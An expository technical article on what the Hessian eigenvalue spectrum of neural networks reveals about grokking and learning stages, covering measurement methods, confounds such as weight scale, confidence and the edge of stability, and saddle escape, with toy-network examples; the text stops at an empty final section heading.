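# What the Hessian Spectrum Shows About Learning Phases and Grokking

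## The Hessian spectrum, grokking and learning stages

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its weights. Its eigenvalues are called the Hessian spectrum, and each one gives the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space. Researchers have studied these eigenvalues since at least the 1990s, mostly to understand how fast a network can train and whether solutions in flat regions of the loss generalize better. More recently, they have asked whether the spectrum also shows when a network changes what it has learned, for instance when it stops relying on memorized examples and begins to answer new ones correctly. Most of the evidence on this question comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

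### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on its training data. The gradient is the list of the loss's first derivatives, one per weight. It gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and training consists of many small steps down that slope. The Hessian describes how the slope changes as the weights change.

A simple example is a network with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. It has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)). The Hessian is a two-by-two matrix with b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both off-diagonal entries.

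At a = b = 1 the loss is zero and all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Here the direction in which both weights grow together has eigenvalue 2. The direction in which one grows while the other shrinks has eigenvalue 0, because the product ab barely moves. Where the gradient is zero, a small step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λs². The gradient is also zero at a = b = 0, so gradient descent started exactly there would never leave. The eigenvalues there are 1 and −1, and the loss curves downward when both weights grow together, so this point is a saddle.

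A real network's Hessian has one eigenvalue per weight, so papers usually report summary numbers. The top eigenvalue, or sharpness, is the largest. The bottom eigenvalue is the smallest, and if it is negative, the loss curves downward in some direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues or, in practice, the number above some chosen threshold.

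| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Top eigenvalue | Bottom eigenvalue | Trace | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | ½ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each number leaves out some information about the loss surface. The trace at the saddle is zero although the loss curves in both directions there, because the positive and negative parts cancel. Subtracting the rank from the number of weights gives the number of directions without curvature, but Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that this count does not separate a direction that is exactly flat from one in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance. In the toy network, the straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) raises the loss by t⁴/2, while moving along the curve ab = 1 leaves it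 unchanged, yet both correspond to the same zero eigenvalue of the Hessian.

### The usual shape of the spectrum

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found that the Hessian spectrum of a trained network has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far from it. Adding weights to the network scaled only the bulk, while changing the data, for example by making the classes harder to separate, moved only the outliers. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) studied much larger image classifiers and found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero for almost all of training.

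The number of outliers is often close to the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports this for an image classifier with 28 million weights. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the outliers stood out far more in networks without batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the current batch of data.

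Too little training data, 50,000 images for 28 million weights, cannot fully explain the many zero eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, notes that this large bulk persists when examples outnumber weights, and even for the expected loss over the entire data distribution, where samples are unlimited. Arjevani traces the pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration of the network. The symmetry there forces many eigenvalues to be equal, and small departures from it split them into the clusters and outliers that experiments find.

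Negative eigenvalues are also common. Large ones dominate the spectrum of a freshly initialized network, but Ghorbani and colleagues saw them vanish within 400 steps, less than 1% of training. The size of the remaining negative eigenvalues relative to the positive ones depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, the squared negative eigenvalues summed to 0.025 and the squared positive ones to 0.179. On the far larger ImageNet, the sums were 0.025 and 0.036. They suggest this is because a network can fit CIFAR-10 completely but not ImageNet.

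Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured its Hessian spectrum 10%, 50% and 100% of the way through. They often found about as many large eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary has tokens, followed by a long tail that falls off as a power law. They also found negative eigenvalues. The spectrum hardly changed between the halfway point and the end, which is discouraging for using it to identify learning phases, although three checkpoints would miss a brief change between them. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text without knowing what the model had trained on, and they call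 the result only indicative.

### Measuring eigenvalues without the matrix

The Hessian of a network with 28 million weights would have nearly 800 trillion entries, too many to write out in practice. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) instead computes the Hessian's product with any chosen vector v. It takes the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiates the result, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary gradient. Repeating this calculation lets us estimate the spectrum.

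Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and rescales it until it lines up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, normally the top one. To find the bottom eigenvalue, *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) describes subtracting the top eigenvalue from every diagonal entry, which makes the bottom one the furthest from zero, and running power iteration again. The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products. After m products, it compresses the Hessian into an m-by-m matrix. Some of this matrix's eigenvalues closely approximate the Hessian's extreme ones, and the rest each represent a group of the others, which gives an estimate of the full spectrum and, given a threshold, of the rank. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. In the toy network at (1, 1), vᵀHv is 4 when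 the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, so the average is 2, the correct trace.

Computing the extreme eigenvalues takes modest compute, but resolving the small ones in the tail takes much more. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 Hessian-vector products per spectrum and stored 750 gigabytes of intermediate vectors across 16 GPUs to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. A count of "non-zero" eigenvalues therefore depends on how small an eigenvalue the measurement can resolve. Because this takes so much compute and storage, few people measure a large model at the hundreds of checkpoints needed to time a transition.

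### Grokking

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights that learned tables of modular arithmetic. (In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 97, as hours do on a clock.) In the paper's best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations, and the other half was used for validation. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

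The delay varies widely with the settings. For a different operation, the product of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that with 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a formula for when generalization began. Doubling the data made it begin about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it begin only 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for about 73% of the variation, so it is only a rough guide.

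Researchers still debate why the delay happens, but most accounts involve two settings of the weights that both fit the training data, a memorizing solution and a generalizing one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats grokking as a move from the first to the second. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the memorizing solution comes first in modular addition. Early in training, a network behaves much like a model that only adjusts how it combines a fixed set of features. The paper proves that such a model can fit the training table but cannot generalize unless it sees a constant fraction of all possible equations. The features themselves change only later. Researchers have also found grokking in image classification, matrix completion and computing greatest common divisors.

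Power and colleagues, who first described grokking, found that adding noise to training improved generalization and suggested that the noise might lead the network to flatter minima. They proposed testing whether measures of flatness track generalization on the tasks they studied.

### Stagewise learning

Other networks go through several transitions in a row. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights on ordinary text. It first learned bigrams (which token tends to follow which), then common longer phrases, and then induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. A stage boundary is a point in training that separates two of these stages.

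Stage boundaries are harder to find here than in grokking, where validation accuracy independently shows when the transition happens. Hoogland and colleagues place the boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient, a measure of how large the low-loss region around the weights is. They then check whether the model's behaviour and internal structure change between boundaries, and find that they do for most stages. A test of a Hessian signal on such a model needs boundaries based on behaviour, because agreement between two geometric quantities would not establish a connection to learning.

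### Four tests for a curvature signal

Many quantities change during training, so a curvature measure that changes around the time of a transition may have done so for reasons unrelated to the transition. Four tests help determine whether the two are related.

The timing test requires the signal to change at the transition on every seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero. All five seeds grokked, at epoch 5,538 on average, with a spread of nearly 3,000 epochs. This spread helps distinguish a signal tied to the transition, which should shift with it from seed to seed, from one tied to the length of training, which will stay at about the same epoch. Averaging the curves over seeds hides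 the difference, and a single run is even less reliable. In a network of 12,000 weights, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that the order in which the computer adds its numbers changed whether the network grokked for a sixth of the seeds, with no detectable change in how often grokking happened overall.

A signal must also be absent from control runs that never make the transition. Good controls for this specificity test are hard to find. Switching off weight decay is not a reliable way to produce one. In the experiments on addition modulo 113, none of the five seeds grokked without weight decay, but the division run of Power and colleagues used none and still generalized after nearly a million steps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a model in which delayed generalization persists without it. A run chosen as a control may therefore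 be a slow run that was stopped too early. Better candidates are tasks the network fails to learn, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which Power and colleagues' transformer only memorized even with 95% of the table, or seeds that fail under settings where other seeds succeed. Runs that generalize without a delay can also serve as controls. Mohamadi and colleagues produced such runs by shrinking the initial weights until training and test accuracy rose together. A signal that also appears in these runs is related to learning the task, not to the delay.

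The invariance test requires a measure to have the same value at any two weight settings that compute the same function, and the table of toy weights shows that the top eigenvalue fails it. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all multiply the input by 1, but their top eigenvalues are 2, 4.25 and 100.01. The bottom eigenvalue is 0 and the exact rank is 1 at all three settings, but a rank counted above a threshold can differ between them. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual Hessian measures of flatness all have this weakness under general changes of coordinates, and that repairs tend to cover only special cases, such as rescaling within layers. This is a practical problem in grokking. Kataria found that the overall size of the weights shrinks steadily during the transition, so a curvature measure can change during the transition because the weights have changed scale.

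The last test is to change the curvature on purpose and see whether the transition changes. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, SAM without weight decay brought the average top eigenvalue below that of the unregularized runs at all five strengths tried, in one case to about a fifteenth, but no seed grokked. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a fuller design that intervenes in both directions. It retrains each network from the same initial weights under a baseline and four interventions. Two are meant to raise a curvature-related quantity, and two are meant to suppress the part of each update that falls outside the few directions along which training mostly moves. The quantity reflects how far the result of two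 updates depends on their order, and is related to the Hessian eigenvalues but is not one of them. An earlier experiment in the same series had found that suppressing movement outside those directions prevented grokking, while raising the curvature had no effect.

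## What changes curvature when nothing new is learned

A change in curvature near a transition is evidence of a new learning phase only if ordinary training would not have produced it. Four things change the Hessian spectrum in most runs, including runs that never move from one phase to another: the network fits its training data more closely, it becomes more confident about examples it already gets right, the scale of its weights drifts, and the learning rate limits how sharp the surrounding region can become.

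### Closer fit

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. Take one training example, let h be the network's output (a single number, for simplicity), and let ℓ be the loss as a function of that output. Applying the chain rule twice gives

Hessian = ℓ″(h) · ∇h ∇hᵀ + ℓ′(h) · ∇²h

Here ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and ∇²h is the matrix of its second derivatives. The part with ∇h ∇hᵀ, usually called the Gauss-Newton matrix, depends on how strongly each weight affects the output. The part with ∇²h carries the factor ℓ′(h), which for squared error is the remaining error, the output minus the target. The Hessian for a whole dataset is the average over its examples.

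In the toy network with output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)², the output-gradient part of the Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off it. The error part has zeros on the diagonal and ab − 1 off it. When the network fits its example, ab equals 1, so the error part is zero.

Only the error part can make an eigenvalue negative. In a direction v, the output-gradient part contributes curvature ℓ″(h)(∇h · v)², which is never negative for squared error or cross-entropy. The Hessian's bottom eigenvalue therefore cannot be lower than the error part's, and unless ∇²h grows, it must approach zero as the errors do. The toy network does the same thing at a = b = 1.1 and a = b = 1.01, only more accurately at the second point. Between these points, its error falls from 0.21 to 0.0201 and its bottom eigenvalue rises from −0.21 to −0.0201.

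Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, model the region around a network that has already reached a low loss as a valley whose walls have curvatures λᵢ that change slowly along the valley floor. If the weights sit at distances θᵢ from the floor, the loss is ½Σθᵢ²λᵢ. Its second derivative along the floor contains the same factors θᵢ², so they predict that any negative curvature there should shrink in proportion to the loss.

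To test this, they trained a network of 6,220 weights on 500 handwritten digits until it reached a minimum. They then continued training with batch sizes from 5 to 250 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the runs settled at different training losses. Across these runs, the sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to the loss. This relationship depends on the shape of the valley. In the toy network, whose valley curves, the negative eigenvalue shrinks with the square root of the loss. In both cases, a negative eigenvalue that shrinks toward zero may mean only that the loss went down.

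Language models always have some error left on their training text. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found small negative eigenvalues throughout the pretraining of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. After warmup, the early period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth of the largest one in absolute value.

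Most large-scale studies compute the Hessian on one small batch of data, and each batch has accidental directions of negative curvature that would cancel in an average over all the data. The smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at least as large as the average of their smallest eigenvalues, so a small batch makes the smallest eigenvalue look too negative on average. Changing the measurement batch between checkpoints can therefore change the measured eigenvalue even if the network stays the same.

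### Growing confidence

The top eigenvalue comes mostly from the output-gradient part, so vanishing errors affect it less. It is more sensitive to the factor ℓ″(h), which depends on the network's confidence when the loss is cross-entropy. With two classes, the network gives the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m measures how strongly the output favors that class. The loss is −log p, and its second derivative with respect to the output is p(1 − p).

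| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | Curvature factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The factor falls about 2,300-fold between margins of 2 and 10, although the network classifies the example correctly at both. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 is one way to raise the margin from 2 to 10. This also makes the output five times as sensitive to the weights of the earlier layers, which multiplies their entries in ∇h ∇hᵀ by 25, but their curvature still falls about 90-fold. The rescaling makes the network look much flatter without changing its predicted class on any input.

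When margins are large, the loss −log p and the curvature factor p(1 − p) are nearly equal, because both approach 1 − p as p approaches 1. A plot of the top eigenvalue late in training may therefore mostly reproduce the loss curve.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, separated confidence from sensitivity in a network trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. Near the end of training, the margins of all ten examples they tracked kept rising and their p(1 − p) factors fell. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian fell too, so the loss surface was getting flatter. Meanwhile, the top eigenvalue of the output-gradient matrix without the p(1 − p) factor rose without a dip, which means the outputs were getting more sensitive to the weights. The same thing happened with all ten classes, where the factor becomes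 a small matrix with p(1 − p) on its diagonal.

This matters for grokking because the network has already fitted its training examples for most of the delay, and its margins can keep growing during that time. The top eigenvalue can then decline for thousands of steps before generalization, but it would also decline in a run that never generalized. Weight decay limits the size of the last layer's weights, but if it also makes the network less confident, the same factor raises the curvature again.

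*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical argument that the Hessian's eigenvalues vanish late in training under cross-entropy. At that stage, once the margin passes about 16, single-precision arithmetic also rounds the gradient on the correct class to exactly zero. The paper attributes the sudden loss spikes known as slingshots to this rounding error.

### Weight scale

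The toy network computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but the Hessian trace, a² + b², is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this holds for a large family of networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

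The Hessian changes, however. Derivatives with respect to weights in the enlarged layer shrink by a factor of α, and those with respect to weights in the reduced layer grow by α. Second derivatives within the enlarged layer are therefore divided by α², those within the reduced layer are multiplied by α², and mixed ones stay the same. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive. A large enough or small enough α raises that entry, and with it the top eigenvalue and the trace, above any chosen number.

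Other definitions of flatness have problems too. The largest rise in loss within a small ball around the minimum can also change under rescaling. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume of the connected low-loss region is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because the curve of equivalent weight settings never ends. All such minima are therefore equally flat by this measure. (The local learning coefficient avoids this by measuring how fast a volume near one point shrinks.) *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that, in networks without ReLUs, the top eigenvalue at a minimum can similarly be arbitrarily high if the weights of any one layer are small enough.

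These results refute any rule that a lower top eigenvalue or trace by itself means better generalization, because two settings can compute the same function, and so generalize equally well, while differing in curvature. They do not show that training ever reaches the artificially sharp settings. In the toy network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² change at the same rate. A run that starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 keeps this difference at 0.09 and ends where the trace is 2.002, so it cannot reach a = 10 and b = 0.1. Networks that start from similar, balanced weights might therefore have comparable curvatures in practice, although Dinh and colleagues' argument shows that this is not guaranteed.

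The argument also does not apply to measures that correct for the size of the weights, such as relative flatness. By Sylvester's law of inertia, rescaling layers in this way changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero. A negative bottom eigenvalue therefore stays negative, but its size can be almost anything.

Weight decay moves the weights along the curve of equivalent settings. Suppose the toy network starts at (10, 0.1) and a decay of strength 0.01 pulls both weights towards zero. The difference a² − b² shrinks exponentially, and the trace drops from 100 to about 2, while the product ab stays within about 1% of 1. On a plot, this would look like the network leaving a sharp solution for a flat one, even though its function has hardly changed. Kataria found that the overall size of the weights shrinks steadily during grokking, so this is a practical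 concern.

Shrinking weights can also raise curvature. If a normalization step after a layer cancels any change in the layer's scale, multiplying the layer's weights by c divides their curvature by c², so weight decay that halves the weights quadruples their curvature. Whether a drop in the weight norm makes the Hessian look sharper or flatter therefore depends on the architecture.

### Step size and the edge of stability

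The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has the most direct effect on the top eigenvalue. On a one-dimensional bowl with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at every step. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a curvature of 20, the factor is −0.8 at a learning rate of 0.09, so the steps converge, and −1.2 at 0.11, so they diverge.

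Classical advice is to keep the learning rate η below 2 divided by the top eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained neural networks using the whole training set for every step, the top eigenvalue tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening. The eigenvalue then hovered at or just above 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stability.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue climbed to 200, the stability limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. The weights then began to bounce along the top eigenvector, and the bouncing grew until the training loss spiked. After that, the loss kept falling unevenly while the top eigenvalue stayed near 200, whereas on a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged. At a smaller learning rate of 2/600,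 the limit was 600, and the top eigenvalue rose throughout training without reaching it.

They also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of a run, after the network had reached the edge of stability. The top eigenvalue immediately started to climb again and stopped only when the network was back at the edge. On a plot that omits the learning rate, this plateau and sudden rise would look like a stage boundary.

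The limit can hide a lot of sharpening. For VGG, a standard image network, Cohen and colleagues followed the path that training would take with infinitely small steps. The top eigenvalue rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 ordinary steps, while training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329. The limit at that rate is 12.5, so a plot of the actual run would not show most of the rise.

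Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and with small or easy datasets, and the top eigenvalue sometimes fell at the start of training. They do not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they do not claim that the top eigenvalue is connected to generalization. The small networks in grokking experiments may not reach the edge, so this has to be measured in each setup.

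Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, changes the limit on curvature. For the standard form with momentum β and learning rate η, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, and Nesterov's variant divides this by 1 + 2β. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. The curvature of the same network trained on the same data can therefore level off at three different values.

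Adam, the standard optimizer in most grokking experiments, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This is equivalent to rescaling every axis of weight space, so the limit applies to a rescaled, or preconditioned, Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P holds the gradient sizes. *Taming Curvature* (2026) gives the limit on its top eigenvalue as about 38/η when Adam's momentum setting is 0.9. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, derive a version with weight decay γ and momentum β₁:

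top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian ≈ (2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At a learning rate of 0.001, even a strong weight decay of 1 lowers this limit by only one part in 2,000. Changes in the preconditioner P matter much more. If all the gradient sizes halve, the preconditioned eigenvalues double although the Hessian is the same, so a network at the edge of stability can train stably with only half as much ordinary curvature. A network that has fitted its training data has small gradients, and Adam may push the Hessian's top eigenvalue down for this reason alone.

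### Measurements in language models

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with a common schedule, in which the learning rate rises during warmup, stays constant and finally decays. The top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during the decay. Here the schedule accounts for the drop, plateau and rise, which a researcher might otherwise read as three learning stages.

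To study larger models, they used a measure that takes less computation. They searched along the update direction for the smallest learning rate that would increase the loss, then divided 2 by it. This takes five or six loss evaluations and no Hessian. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the measure fell quickly at first, then increased through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. It increased again during a second stage of training on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The learning rate was falling throughout both increases, so the rising limit on curvature could account for them.

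The measure that takes less compute can also change when no eigenvalue does. On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, it equals an average of all the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. If the gradient turns towards the top eigenvector, the average rises. In small image networks trained on the full dataset, Kalra and colleagues saw the top eigenvalue rise gradually while this measure stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit. A researcher using only this measure could easily mistake that jump for a sudden transition.

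Cai and colleagues tested the stability of more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs. With random batches, the stability limit depends on how much the Hessian varies from batch to batch, so comparing the top eigenvalue with 2/η is not enough to tell whether training is stable. They replaced the loss at each checkpoint with its quadratic approximation, added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, which places the run at the edge of stability.

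Many, but not all, of the checkpoints were at the edge of stability. Runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent more of their training there than runs with 256. A large enough cut in the learning rate moved a run off the edge permanently, but after a smaller cut the run could return. When the learning rate was far too high, training went past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the highest stable rate in the simulation was only about a tenth of the actual rate. The learning rate may therefore control the top eigenvalue in one run of a model but not in another, or during only part of a run.

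How curvature behaves also depends on the optimizer. Muon, which many developers now use to train language models, replaces each layer's gradient with a matrix that stretches all the directions it acts on equally, so the size of the gradient no longer sets the size of the update. When plain gradient descent runs on a one-dimensional bowl with curvature 2/η, steps stop lowering the loss and each update exactly reverses the last one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, found that these two effects no longer coincide under Muon without momentum, in models with up to a billion weights. A version of the top eigenvalue adapted to Muon still levelled off, but the curvature along the updates reached its own limit earlier, and successive updates stayed far from exact reversal. A plateau in one of these quantities therefore does not imply a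 plateau in the others.

### Batch noise and the choice of optimizer

Cohen and colleagues' precise limit applies when every step uses the full dataset. With small random batches, the top eigenvalue did not always settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches gave lower values. With a batch size of 8 and cross-entropy loss, it fell through most of training.

Wei and Schwab derived a related effect on the trace in a network that already sits in a low-loss valley. If S is the batch size, M the number of training examples and T the trace, the average change in T per step is about

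−(η²/4S) · (1 − S/M) · ‖∇T‖²

where ∇T is the slope of the trace along the valley floor. The change is never positive, and it is zero when the batch is the whole dataset. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift four times as fast, and with 50,000 examples, cutting the batch size from 500 to 50 makes it about ten times as fast. The derivation assumes that the batch noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature and that the weights settle quickly across the valley while moving slowly along it.

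They checked the prediction on two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. From each point in training, they ran noiseless gradient descent to a nearby low-loss point and estimated the Hessian trace there. The trace fell on average in both networks. It kept falling slightly after the validation loss started to rise, so the drift towards flatness continued while generalization got worse.

In another experiment, they trained networks first on a mixture of correctly labelled images and images with shuffled labels, then on the correctly labelled images alone, without batch noise. The resulting solutions fitted the clean data but were poor. When they switched the noise on, both the trace and the validation loss fell. The first experiment shows that the same flattening can occur with or without an improvement, so this second result alone does not establish that flattening explains the improvement.

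Optimizers also change which weights produce the curvature. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SAM and Adam, using five random starts. They computed the top three eigenvectors about every 100 steps. Under SGD, the leading eigenvector gradually stabilized. Under Adam, it kept changing until it differed from its earlier direction nearly as much as the leading eigenvectors of two unrelated random networks differ from each other. The result for SAM was between the two.

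Adam also concentrated the leading eigenvector on very few weights, roughly ten out of about 90,000, whereas SGD spread it more and more evenly. These differences held across most batch sizes and learning rates, but not when every step used the full dataset. A large rotation of the top eigenvector is therefore normal under Adam and would be weak evidence of a stage boundary. Eigenvectors can also swap places when their eigenvalues cross, so the leading one changes abruptly even though the set of steep directions stays the same.

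### Controls for each cause

To control for fit, researchers should compare checkpoints with the same training loss. They can plot the bottom eigenvalue against loss instead of time, for runs that make the transition and runs that do not. If all the runs lie on one curve, the eigenvalue gives no information beyond the loss. Researchers should also measure it on the full training set, or at least on the same large batch every time, to keep the bias that Cai and colleagues describe from changing between checkpoints.

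The most direct way to control for confidence is to measure the output-gradient matrix without the p(1 − p) factor, as Cohen and colleagues did. Another way is to repeat the experiment with squared error, for which the factor is always 1. Squared error is realistic for grokking, since Liu and colleagues note that many demonstrations of grokking without weight decay used it. If margins are large, the loss should be computed in double precision.

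To check whether weight scale explains a change in curvature, researchers need to record each layer's norm at every checkpoint. In a trained ReLU network, they can also double the weights of one layer, halve those of the next and measure the curvature again. If this moves the top eigenvalue or trace as much as the supposed transition did, scale alone could explain the result, and a measure that corrects for weight size should replace the raw eigenvalue.

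The step-size control is to keep the learning rate η and batch size constant through the transition, then repeat the run at half the learning rate. For full-batch gradient descent, a plateau in the top eigenvalue that comes from the edge of stability will be about twice as high in the second run. Reporting the top eigenvalue multiplied by η/2 also helps, because this value is close to 1 at the edge. For Adam with a momentum of 0.9, the corresponding value is the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian multiplied by η/38. Researchers should also track the ordinary top eigenvalue, as *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) does at every epoch for Muon and RMSProp. If only the preconditioned value changes at the transition, the cause may be the optimizer's gradient estimates rather than a change in the loss surface.

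## Negative curvature and the end of learning plateaus

A learning plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes before dropping suddenly. Physicists described plateaus in small two-layer networks as early as 1995. Of the curvature signals, the bottom eigenvalue has the clearest theoretical connection to the end of a plateau, because when the network is near a saddle, a negative eigenvalue gives its escape speed. This connection fails for some saddles, and the experiments that look for it in transformers have weak controls.

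### Escape from a saddle

If the toy network's target is s instead of 1, the loss is ½(ab − s)². The eigenvalues at the saddle a = b = 0 are then s and −s instead of 1 and −1, and the loss still curves downward when both weights grow together.

Suppose both weights start at the same small value ε. They then stay equal, and gradient descent with very small steps changes their common value w at the rate

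dw/dt = w(s − w²)

While w² is much smaller than s, w grows exponentially, as ε·exp(st). The growth rate s is the bottom eigenvalue with its sign reversed. The weights have to grow from ε to √s, which takes a time of about

(1/s) · ln(√s/ε)

In the exact solution, the product ab is halfway to its target at this time. The weights grow by the same percentage per unit of time, but the loss looks flat for most of the time before then because ab is still tiny.

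If we train two of these networks side by side on the sum of their losses, one with s = 1 and one with s = 0.1, the formula gives escape times of about 7 and 58 for ε = 0.001.

| Time | Product with target 1 | Product with target 0.1 | Total loss | Bottom eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.505 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.000003 | 0.484 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.546 | 0.000004 | 0.108 | −0.10 |
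| 20 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.003 | −0.05 |
| 58 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.00 |

The lowest eigenvalue rises in steps from −1 to −0.1 to zero, and the loss drops at each step. On each plateau, this eigenvalue is the negative of the largest remaining error, because errors produce the negative eigenvalues.

The bottom eigenvalue still gives information that the loss does not. On the second plateau, the loss is 0.005 because one product has yet to reach its target of 0.1. A hundred products that had yet to reach targets of 0.01 would give the same loss, but the bottom eigenvalue would be −0.01 and the wait would be about 460 instead of 58.

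The eigenvalue determines the rate of escape, but the escape time also depends on where training starts. If ε is a hundred times smaller, the plateaus have the same eigenvalues but end at about 12 and 104. A network that starts with a = −b never escapes, because it converges to the saddle along the direction with positive curvature.

### A plateau with a Hessian of zeros

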